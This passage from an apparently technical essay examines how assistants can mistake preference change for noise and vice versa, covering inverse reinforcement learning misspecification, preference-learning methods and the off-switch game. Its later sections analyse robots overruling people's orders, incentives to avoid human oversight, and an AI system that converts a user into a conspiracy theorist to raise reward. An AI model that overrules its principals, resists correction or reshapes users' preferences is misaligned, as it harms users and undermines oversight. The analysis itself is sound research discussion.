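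The conclusion about prices needs some care because, with two goods, a fall in smoking while tobacco becomes relatively more expensive can never produce a contradiction within one group. Such contradictions can arise only when the relative price stopped rising or the group's estimated smoking went up. The method also requires all six groups to share the same underlying utility function, so some of the taste variation it reports reflects lasting differences between light and heavy smokers rather than change over time.

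The survey also questioned different households each year. To link households across years, Adams and colleagues assume that people keep their place in the ranking of smokers within their education group. If one person gave up smoking and another took it up, the distribution of purchases would be the same and the method would detect no change.

Moreover, what economists call a change in taste may be a change in belief. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Someone who had always cared about their heart might have stopped smoking when they learned of the risk. Their α_t would fall, but their θ would stay the same if it measures how much they value pleasure and health.

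### If shoppers make mistakes

Adams and colleagues assume that people always buy the best basket they can afford. They resampled the survey data 1,000 times, which allows for sampling error but not for shoppers' mistakes.

In the example, suppose the person preferred the first basket all along. In year 2, they spent £32 on a basket they liked less than one that cost £30, so they wasted at least £2, or about 6% of their budget. An analyst who assumes people waste no more than 5% must conclude that the person's tastes changed, but one who allows 10% need not. The analyst has to choose this limit before the purchases can show whether tastes changed, as with the limit ε on a person's errors in inverse reinforcement learning.

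More data would not solve this problem. Each new purchase can contradict earlier ones but cannot remove an existing contradiction, so the smallest taste change that fits the whole record cannot shrink as purchases are added. If a person with fixed tastes keeps making random mistakes, their tastes will probably appear to have changed once the record is long enough.

### Comparing the three records

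The records differ in what repeats and in what would count as evidence of change.

| | Chatbot ratings | Mice in the maze | Tobacco purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What repeats | One person scores the same reply again | Mice make similar trips | Similar people buy the same goods at new prices |
| What counts as change | Nothing, as the scheme has no such category | Goal weights that shift in the same way on every trip | Purchases that no fixed taste can explain |
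| How it treats errors | Sorts them by content | Assumes the Boltzmann rule | Assumes there are none |
| What could be mistaken for change | Different earlier conversations | Having just drunk, or the way trips end | Mistakes, new beliefs or differences between groups |

The tobacco method is the only one of the three that can rule out every fixed preference, but it has to assume that shoppers make no mistakes. The maze model allows for mistakes but can only detect repeated changes. Neither method can show that a particular person changed their mind once.

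The chatbot ratings are closest to the data an assistant would have, and would be the easiest to improve. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8% of the items. Repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost, and in their example, each person rating 2,000 items would rate 100 of them twice. Developers could separate noise from change, as true-and-error models do, by putting half of the repeats in the same session and half several weeks later, though 100 repeats would reveal only large changes in any one person.

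## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

Mistaking a change of preference for noise distorts the inferred reward differently from mistaking noise for a change. Suppose the user's preference did change after the tenth meeting. An assistant that pools all twenty choices estimates P(A) at 0.6. Like the averaging predictor described earlier, it infers that the summary's reward is 0.41 higher than the alternative's, when it is actually 0.85 lower.

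The pooled estimate doesn't describe the user at any time. If only the weight on detail changed, it rose from 1.0 to 4.05, but the pooled fit puts it at 2.79. Even after a thousand choices, half from before the change and half from after it, the assistant would still put P(A) at 0.6, with much more confidence. A larger change can hide the preference altogether. If the user went from picking the summary 90% of the time to 10%, they would look indifferent, despite having had a strong preference at every meeting.

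Now suppose the user's preference is fixed and P(A) is always 0.6, but the assistant counts only the last five choices. It will infer that the user prefers the report whenever at least three of those five are reports, which happens 32% of the time. This error does shrink with more data, to 17% with a window of 21 choices and about 7% with a window of 51.

The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimate of P(A) after the twentieth meeting.

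| Choices used | P(A) fell from 0.9 to 0.3 after meeting 10 | P(A) fixed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Last 10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| All 20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

A window of ten meetings does fairly well in both cases, but only because the change happened exactly ten meetings earlier, and the assistant does not have that information.

Both mistakes concern how θ changes. Most research on wrong models of people instead holds θ fixed and studies what happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner.

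### When a small error stays small

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In their setup, the observer picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely under the model. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when both give every action the same probability.

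The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true θ is at a squared distance from the inferred θ of more than half the largest possible. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like high or low numbers. The real person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that if they like low numbers, they also greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one high number. The interval is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, but if the only recorded choice falls inside it, the observer concludes that the person likes high numbers.

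Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it requires the person's bias to fall exactly where the data are. It also has no counterpart in a long record of choices between two documents, because two models that give nearly the same probability of opening the summary must imply nearly the same value difference, unless the choice is almost certain.

The encouraging result needs two conditions. Only one θ may fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ varies, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. Hong and colleagues require this curvature, called strong log-concavity, of both the real person and the assumed model. On average over datasets, it then follows that

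squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average KL divergence in the situations the person encounters.

With unlimited data, a lower bound c on the assumed model's curvature is enough to limit the error in the inferred θ. The best-fitting θ can improve on the fit of the true θ by at most D. If the true θ is a distance e from the best-fitting θ, it fits worse by at least ce²/2, so e² cannot exceed 2D/c.

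For example, suppose the summary is worth 2.2 more than the report, but one time in five the user opens a file at random. They then open the summary 82% of the time instead of 90%. An assistant that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers a difference of 1.52, an error of 0.68. If the assistant considers only differences between −2.2 and 2.2, c is about 0.09 and the bound on the error is 0.81. If it considers differences up to 5 in either direction, c falls to 0.007 and the bound rises to about 3, so a linear bound can still be loose.

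Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, this comes to 900, far too large to guarantee anything useful.

Their experiments are more reassuring than that figure. In three simulated gridworlds, a person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth less. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land, and the simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred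 reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the inferred landing site became more accurate. But they improved the model by mixing in the imitation, which served as the correct answer. A team that refined its model by guesswork could fix one bias and introduce another, so its inferred reward might improve less steadily.

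### Getting the kind of bias wrong

A larger error is to assume the wrong kind of bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality: Boltzmann noise, misjudged control over chance events, optimism or pessimism, loss aversion, caring mainly about the best moment of an experience, two forms of short-sightedness, and hyperbolic discounting. They tested each on 20 small random decision problems with 64 possible rewards, and on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two prizes.

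In the random problems, when the observer knew the person's bias and had enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion was, at its best setting, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality. The grid gave similar results. The researchers also prove that this advantage can be as large as possible. In their example, a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about how much better one action is than the other, while the rate at which a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse action reveals it exactly.

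The researchers also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. The table shows the results when the observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. The first column of results comes from Bayesian inference, where random guessing would score 25%. The other two come from a method that estimates a single set of reward weights.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred to true weights (1 = same direction) | Return from driving by the inferred reward (1 = best) |
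|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of how much they cared about speed. The short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed that preference.

These benefits disappear if the observer gets the bias wrong. When the observer assumed that every simulated person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimate could end up worse than if it had seen no behaviour at all. This mistake affected the estimate much more than which bias the person had. For example, a short-sighted person on the grid walks to a small prize because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the distant prize can't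 be worth much more.

The observer did not need an exact model, however. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two forms of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring short-sightedness. But each simulated person had only one bias, and a real user probably has several.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice a cheaper, larger one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

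In random simulations, the median loss in the robot's performance was zero for every type of mistake tested, but some losses were severe. In one grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered routes that avoided both. It therefore badly misjudged the person's preferences, and acting on its conclusions led to a loss of 0.67, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

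The same mistake could make the user's preferences appear to drift. If the assistant's menu hid the report at most of the first ten meetings, the user would have opened mainly summaries because there was usually no alternative. An assistant that thought both files were always visible would infer that the user strongly preferred summaries and then changed their mind.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

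Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the assumed model of the person are harmless. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that reproduces the person's behaviour under that model. An error is harmless if every reward the observer could find is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent by the weaker standard if they have the same best policies, and by the stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

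By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates almost any pattern of error, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. Doubling β halves every inferred value difference but leaves the ranking unchanged. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

A wrong β can distort the reward inferred from a short record, even if inference would tolerate the error with unlimited data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that inference was poor when the observer assumed β = 10 but the feedback was much noisier. Suppose one document is worth 1 more than the other and the user's β is 0.5. If the user chooses the report once, the odds that it is the better document should rise by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.6.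 An observer who assumes β = 5 raises them by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, although the user picks the worse document 38% of the time.

The Boltzmann model is not robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead, even by the weaker standard. Suppose a user chooses whether to read a background paper before a meeting. Reading has an immediate value a and adds b to the value of the meeting one step later, so the choice reveals only the sum a + γb, where γ is the user's discount factor. If γ = 0.95, a = 0.05 and b = 1, reading is worth 1 in total.

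An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 can explain the same choices with a = 91 and b = −100, because 91 − 90 = 1. But at the user's real discount factor, that reward makes reading worth 91 − 95 = −4, so the best policy is to skip the paper. Skalse and Abate show that the same problem affects nearly any model with exponential discounting, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Mistakes about where actions lead cause a similar problem, because two rewards can have the same average under one set of outcome probabilities and different averages under another.

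Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the all-or-nothing standard with a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that do not affect the ranking of policies, rescale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated pairs are close to 0.5. If the observer has the discount factor or the transition dynamics even slightly wrong, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. In one example, two rewards are indistinguishable for a walker on slippery ground, but on firm ground one favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

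They also prove that if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee any distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards. Under the Boltzmann model, a user who values the summary 0.01 more than the report opens it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference opens it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

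These results need not conflict with the linear bound of Hong and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. Reward differences of 0.01 and −0.01 between two documents are numerically close but rank the documents in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate object that numerical closeness is weak evidence that a reward is safe to act on. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward and for leaving the log-concavity condition largely unexamined. But rescaling every reward to the same length gives a trivial preference as much weight as a strong one, even though a nearly indifferent user loses little if the assistant picks the wrong document.

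Skalse and Abate's theorems also describe the worst case over all possible rewards. The observer in the reading example went wrong by accepting a reward with an enormous pleasure followed by an enormous penalty. If it had limited b to between −5 and 5, every reward it could infer would have made reading worth at least 0.75 at the user's real discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true reward.

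### If the reward moved while the data were collected

All of these results assume a fixed reward, so any conclusions about a person whose reward changed are inferences from the theorems and experiments, not findings of the papers.

The negative results should still hold when the reward can change. A fixed reward is a special case of a reward that can change, so allowing change adds possible explanations and removes none. An observer with the wrong discount factor would have no better guarantee than when the reward is fixed.

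The linear bound still holds in a weaker form. The assistant can compare the pooled record, where P(A) is 0.6, with the Boltzmann model's prediction for the user's current preference, where P(A) is 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.19, so with c = 0.09 the error in the value difference can be at most 2.1, and the actual error is 1.25. The Boltzmann rule and β are exactly right here, so the whole divergence comes from drift. Hong and colleagues' hopeful conclusion that better models of people lead to better rewards therefore holds only if the model of how θ changes also improves.

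How much an error in the planner matters depends on what changed. If preferences are fixed and only β varies, the best option is still the most common choice in every period, so pooling the periods identifies it correctly. If preferences change, pooling may identify the wrong option. Suppose a user opens the summary 50% of the time, an audio version 40% and the report 10%, and later opens the report 50% of the time, the audio version 40% and the summary 10%. With the same number of choices in each period, the pooled shares are 30% for the summary, 40% for the audio version and 30% for the report, so the assistant infers that the user likes the audio version best, which was never true.

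An assistant that knew when the change happened could fit the two periods separately. With enough data, it would then rank the options correctly in each period, even if it had the wrong β or if β had also changed. But it could not tell how far the values had moved, because β and the scale of the reward are confounded.

Overestimating β becomes more dangerous if the assistant allows for drift. Suppose it was certain at the last meeting that the user preferred the summary, and it now allows a 5% chance that the preference has flipped. The user then opens the report. If the documents differ in reward by 1 and the assistant correctly assumes β = 0.5, the probability of a flip rises to 8%. If it assumes β = 5, the probability rises to 89%, so it will treat most slips as changes of mind.

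The results on informative biases also apply to preference change, because behaviour that does not depend on a preference cannot reveal a change in it. If the driver who plans seven steps ahead came to care more about speed, they would keep merging in much the same way, whereas a short-sighted driver might start to overtake. But an observer could attribute the overtaking to a change in preference only if it knew that the driver had not become more or less short-sighted.

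Besides the observer who ignored learning, Giles and Chan tested one who wrongly assumed that an experienced person was still learning. That observer also learned almost nothing about the reward. Under either mistake, later runs were more informative than the earliest ones. Giving recent choices more weight may therefore help whether the early choices reflect inexperience or an old preference, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

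In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) allow the reward to change over time. They adapt a method that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons between responses, and reduce each comparison's weight exponentially with its age. They divide the error into a learning term, caused by limited data, and a tracking term, caused by drift. Their bound on the loss is proportional to B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons and B limits the total movement of the parameters. For a given B, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods with a fixed reward. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows with n and the bound stops shrinking.

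Son and colleagues simulated drift by switching the source of the preference labels partway through 100 time steps. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the ordinary method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points less accurately than the weighted one. With no drift, the two performed about equally well. But for one dataset, the researchers used the known time of the switch to set how fast old comparisons lost weight. The weighted method also assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule with the same β throughout, so a fall in attention would look like a weaker preference.

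## How each mistake changes what an assistant does

The two mistakes are not equally harmful. An assistant that misses a change keeps serving the user's old preference, while one that mistakes slips for changes keeps abandoning a preference the user still has.

### Updating too slowly or too quickly

Suppose the assistant uses the user's weekly ratings to estimate how much detail to include. As before, q is the variance of the weekly drift and r the variance of the noise in each rating. The assistant moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new rating. If its error had variance P last week, this week it has variance

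(1 − K)²(P + q) + K²r.

The first part is the old error and the latest drift that the update has not removed. The second is the noise that the update lets in. In the long run the error settles at a constant level, so this expression equals P, and

P = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [K(2 − K)].

The table gives this long-run error for r = 1. The second column shows the ratio of drift to noise at which each K would be best.

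| K | Ratio q/r that K suits | Error if q = 0.04 | Error if the preference is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.04, the best K is 0.18. An assistant that uses K = 0.02 has underestimated the ratio of drift to noise about a hundredfold, and one that uses K = 0.8 has overestimated it eightyfold. Both do badly, but only underestimating the ratio can make the error P grow without limit. As K approaches 0, P approaches q/(2K), so K = 0.002 gives an error of about 10. At K = 1, the assistant copies the latest rating, and its error is r.

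The error grows without limit, but it takes time to build up. An assistant that starts with a perfect estimate and never updates it has an error of 0.04 after one week, and takes 25 weeks to do as badly as one that copies every rating. The unlimited growth also depends on the preference following a random walk. If the preference instead varies around a personal norm, an assistant that always assumes the norm has an error no larger than the variance of the preference. If the preference changes once and then stays the same, even an assistant that updates slowly eventually catches up.

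If the preference never changes, overreaction is the only danger, and the assistant that uses K = 0.8 has 66 times the error of the one that uses K = 0.02. So the asymmetry favours faster updating only if lasting drift is likely, and q and r are hard to estimate from short records.

### Obeying a new instruction

Some decisions are all or nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

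Suppose the assistant gives a 1% probability that her preference changed just before this request, and believes that 5% of her requests are slips. The odds that she has changed are then

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 0.19,

which is a probability of 16%. If slips are independent, each further request for fast food multiplies the odds by 19, so the probability rises to 78% after two requests and 99% after three.

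But slips may come in runs, for example during a stressful week. Suppose a new slip still begins 5% of the time, but each slip is followed by another 80% of the time. The first request again raises the probability that her preference has changed to 16%. The second and third requests are each only 0.95/0.8 = 1.19 times as likely if her preference has changed as if it has not, so they raise the probability to just 19% and then 21%. The probability passes 50% only after eleven requests in a row.

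An assistant that wrongly assumes slips are independent would therefore be almost certain after three requests that Alice had changed, when it should have put the probability at 21%. One that wrongly assumes slips come in runs would keep refusing her for ten requests, although three were enough evidence that she had changed.

The assistant's decision should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly refusing Alice is as bad as wrongly obeying her, it should obey once the probability passes 50%. If wrongly refusing is more than 5.2 times as bad, it should obey the first request. It could also ask her to confirm, which would help if the request was a slip of the tongue but much less if it came from a bad week. A deliberate instruction is probably less prone to slips than an ordinary choice. With a slip rate of 0.5%, the first request would give a probability of 67%.

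Even if we were certain that Alice's preference had changed, that would not settle what the assistant should do, because she made her original request to bind her later self.

### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

An assistant that is sure of a person's preferences but doubts their judgement has a reason to overrule them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a robot designed to do what is best for a person but unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch the robot off.

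A simple version has two possible values for the action, 1 if it helps the person and −1 if it harms them. The robot believes with probability p that the action helps, and the person judges correctly with probability c. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 on average. Waiting is worth

pc − (1 − p)(1 − c) = p + c − 1.

If p is at least one half, waiting is better only when c is greater than p, meaning that the robot trusts the person's judgement more than its own. Alice's assistant is 99% sure that her old preference still holds and thinks she is right 95% of the time, so it overrules her first request. The odds calculation gave the same answer, since it put the probability that her preference had changed at 16%, which is below one half.

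Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general rule. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply π rises with the action's true value. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's choice responds to the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled its best guess at random. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, E[π′] equals β × E[π(1 − π)]. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so that a higher value means a less rational person.) A perfectly rational person never gives the robot a reason to avoid oversight, but a person who makes mistakes can. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool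 should not offer the toddler a prominent off switch.

Missing a change of preference pushes both p and c in the wrong direction. In the record of twelve summaries and eight reports, the user's preference changed after the tenth meeting. An assistant that assumes a fixed preference for summaries estimates that the user picks the document they prefer only 60% of the time, although they followed the preference they had at the time in 16 of the 20 choices. If the assistant initially thought the user was equally likely to prefer either document, the record makes it 84% sure that they prefer the summary. Since 84% is more than 60%, it sends the summary without asking. A longer record with the same shares would make it even more confident, while its estimate of the user's reliability would stay at 60%.

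An assistant that mistakes noise for change, by contrast, stays uncertain about the current preference and so asks for approval too often. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty makes the robot easier to correct but less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. The paper covers a single decision, though, and the person's response is the robot's only new evidence.

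In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns over many rounds while the person's θ stays fixed. In each round the person gives an order, and the robot may do something else if it estimates that this would serve the person better. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot eventually outperforms one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best according to its estimate of θ.

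Suppose that, for the user whose preference changes, the assistant always sends the document ordered more often so far, and that orders arrive exactly in the expected proportions. For the first ten meetings, the summary is worth 2.2 more than the report, and the user orders the report by mistake 10% of the time. Overruling those mistakes gains about 0.22 per meeting, or 2.2 in total. The user then comes to prefer the report by 0.85 and orders it 70% of the time, but summaries stay ahead in the total count until meeting 30. During those twenty meetings, the assistant refuses all fourteen orders for the report and loses 0.85 each time, or 11.9 in total. Over all thirty meetings, an assistant that obeyed every order would have done better by 9.7.

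Milli and colleagues prove that a robot relying on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ takes the same actions even if it has the wrong β. This protects it from the effects of misjudging how noisy the person is, but not from a change in θ. They also propose a check for robots whose model leaves out something the person cares about. During a trial period of, say, ten orders, the robot tests whether each order, taken alone, fits some value of θ, and it remains obedient if many do not. This check would miss preference drift, because a user who orders the summary one week and the report the next gives two orders that each make sense alone.

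### Learners that confuse noise with change

So far the assistant has used a fixed K or a fixed slip rate. A more flexible assistant would adjust that value as the record became more erratic, but if it can recognise only one cause of the erratic behaviour, it will adjust in the wrong direction.

In the weekly ratings example, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, and the best K is 0.46. The change from one rating to the next has variance q + 2r = 1.2. If this variance rises to 2.2, either the noise has doubled to r = 1 or the drift has risen to q = 1.2. The table compares the best response with those of two learners that use only the size of the changes.

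| What happened | Best K | K if the learner assumes the noise is constant | K if the learner assumes the drift is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise doubled | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Drift rose sixfold | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

When the noise doubles, K should fall from 0.46 to 0.36, but the learner that assumes constant noise raises it to 0.76. Its long-run error is 0.62, compared with a minimum of 0.36. When the drift rises, the learner that assumes constant drift lowers K instead of raising it, and its error is 0.95 rather than 0.38.

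Piray and Daw found the same reversals in simulations of learners that tracked the size of drift, noise or both. They argue that some animals behave this way. In experiments by Holland and Gallagher, an unexpected change in training made healthy rats learn faster afterwards, but rats with amygdala damage learned more slowly. A simulated learner that treats drift as small and constant behaves like the damaged rats.

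*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's wandering corresponds to drift, and the wind that blew the bags off course corresponds to noise. On average, people updated faster when the bird wandered more and slower when the wind was stronger, as they should.

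Fang and Piray classified 526 people as responding correctly to both noise and drift, 349 as updating faster when the noise increased, and 315 as updating more slowly when the drift increased. The other 1,342 fitted none of these groups. Because the groups were based on measured responses, measurement error probably put some people in the two reversed groups. But measurement error alone is unlikely to explain why those two groups also differed in their questionnaire answers. People who treated noise as change reported relatively more anxiety and depression, and people who treated change as noise reported relatively more gambling and similar behaviour.

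People may find noise harder to recognise if nobody tells them about it. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025), 70 people chose between shapes that brought varying wins and losses. They learned faster when the underlying values changed more, but did not consistently slow down when outcomes became noisier. When the values were fairly stable, they even learned faster with more noise. A simulated learner with only approximate estimates of noise and change reproduced this pattern. In Fang and Piray's task, by contrast, the story of the bird and the wind had told people that there were two separate causes.

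All these learners were judging an environment, not another person's preferences, so the experiments are not direct evidence about AI assistants. They are relevant because an assistant that tracks a user's preference through noisy ratings has the same mathematical problem as a person who tracks a bird through the wind.

### Discounting old data or correcting for noise

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons between responses can choose a remedy for either problem. Son and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that fits the Boltzmann rule to such comparisons, to account for drift. They point out that methods that assume fixed preferences treat changes over time as noise in the labels.

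Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt it for noise. They assume that people's true preferences are fixed, but that each recorded comparison has a known probability ε, below one half, of being the wrong way round. If L is DPO's usual measure of error, they replace it with

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded order) − ε × L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average over the random reversals, this equals the error DPO would have measured on correct labels. The correction makes the estimate less precise, increasing the bound on the error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 if a tenth of the labels are wrong and 5 if two-fifths are. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, offsetting a factor of 5 takes 25 times as many comparisons. In experiments with artificially reversed labels, the method was more robust than ordinary DPO. *Lightweight Robust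 Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead addresses noisy labels by modelling uncertainty about the preference probabilities.

Each remedy makes the other problem worse. In the record where P(A) fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the pooled share of summaries is 0.6. If the assistant assumes that 30% of the choices are recorded the wrong way round, the corrected share is

(0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

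The correction has strengthened a preference that the user no longer has. Discounting earlier choices would do better here, but it wastes data if P(A) has been 0.6 all along. An assistant that reduces the weight of every earlier choice by a fifth each time the user makes a new one never has more than about nine choices' worth of evidence. It would favour the wrong document roughly a quarter of the time, however long the record is.

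Developers could use both remedies together, but they would have to choose ε and the rate of discounting. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate value on data left out of training. If the left-out comparisons are a random sample of the whole record, this favours an assistant that predicts the mixture of old and new preferences. Testing on only the most recent comparisons would avoid that, though a burst of recent noise could still distort the results.

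### Forgetting selectively

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed PEARL to forget only what has become outdated. For each user, a small neural network predicts how highly they would rate several candidate replies. PEARL adds a bonus to each prediction and picks the reply with the highest total. The bonus is larger for replies the network is uncertain about, and for users whose recent ratings it predicted badly. When a prediction error is larger than usual for that user, PEARL also restores some of its uncertainty about replies with similar features, without changing its confidence about other features.

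Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed rate of exploration is best in all conditions. While preferences are stable, trying uncertain replies wastes opportunities, but after preferences change, an assistant that never explores takes longer to recover. This trade-off is plausible, but their proof is flawed because they derive an upper limit on the loss from exploration at each choice, then treat it as a lower limit. For instance, if the network is equally uncertain about every reply, a fixed exploration bonus changes no choices, so the assistant loses nothing.

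They tested PEARL on ratings from the PRISM collection. After training the network on half of each user's data, they reversed the ratings of some users, so that the best reply became the worst. The network then went through the remaining data ten times. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. "Greedy" picks the reply with the highest predicted rating but keeps learning.

| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | Greedy | No further learning | Random choice | PEARL's lead over greedy after one pass |
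|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 | Not reported |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 | −0.013 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.004 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 | 0.047 |

After ten passes through the same conversations, PEARL led by 2 to 4.6 points out of 100 when preferences had changed, and lost almost nothing when they had not. But a real user would not repeat the same conversations ten times. In the last column, which is closer to normal use, PEARL was clearly ahead only when three-quarters of users had changed their preferences, and it was behind when a quarter had.

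PEARL also beat methods that forget everything at the same rate, leading discounting by 3 to 6 points and sliding windows by 8 to 10. The sliding windows were at a disadvantage, though, because the longest held only 1,000 interactions from all users combined. Each pass contained about 3,700, so most of a user's data was dropped before that user appeared again.

The reversals also don't test the partial change that motivated the method, in which a user's taste for detail changes but their concern for accuracy does not. The PRISM experiments completely reversed a changed user's ratings, and with them any preference for accuracy. A second experiment made the change gradual, but it still ended in complete reversal, and greedy did better while preferences were changing. The researchers did not test continual drift, which they consider unrealistic.

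The experiments did not test bursts of noise either. A separate simulation included random errors, but these were small and constant in size. PRISM contains people's ordinary inconsistencies, but no experiment made some users temporarily careless.

This matters because PEARL reacts immediately to a large error. A user's new average error is 30% of the old average plus 70% of the latest error. If the average is 0.1 and one careless rating is off by 0.5, the new average is 0.38, so the exploration bonus nearly quadruples. Two ordinary ratings bring the average back to about 0.13, so a single careless rating does little harm. A run of them would keep the bonus high and also become training data, and PEARL would respond much as it does to a real change.

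### When the assistant causes the change

An assistant can also change the preference it is trying to learn. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward MDPs allow for this with the rule

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action. Their θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, such as beliefs and emotions. An assistant that corrected a false belief would therefore change θ in their sense, but not in the narrower sense of what the person values.

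In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step earns another 100. A system that maximises the sum of the values Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

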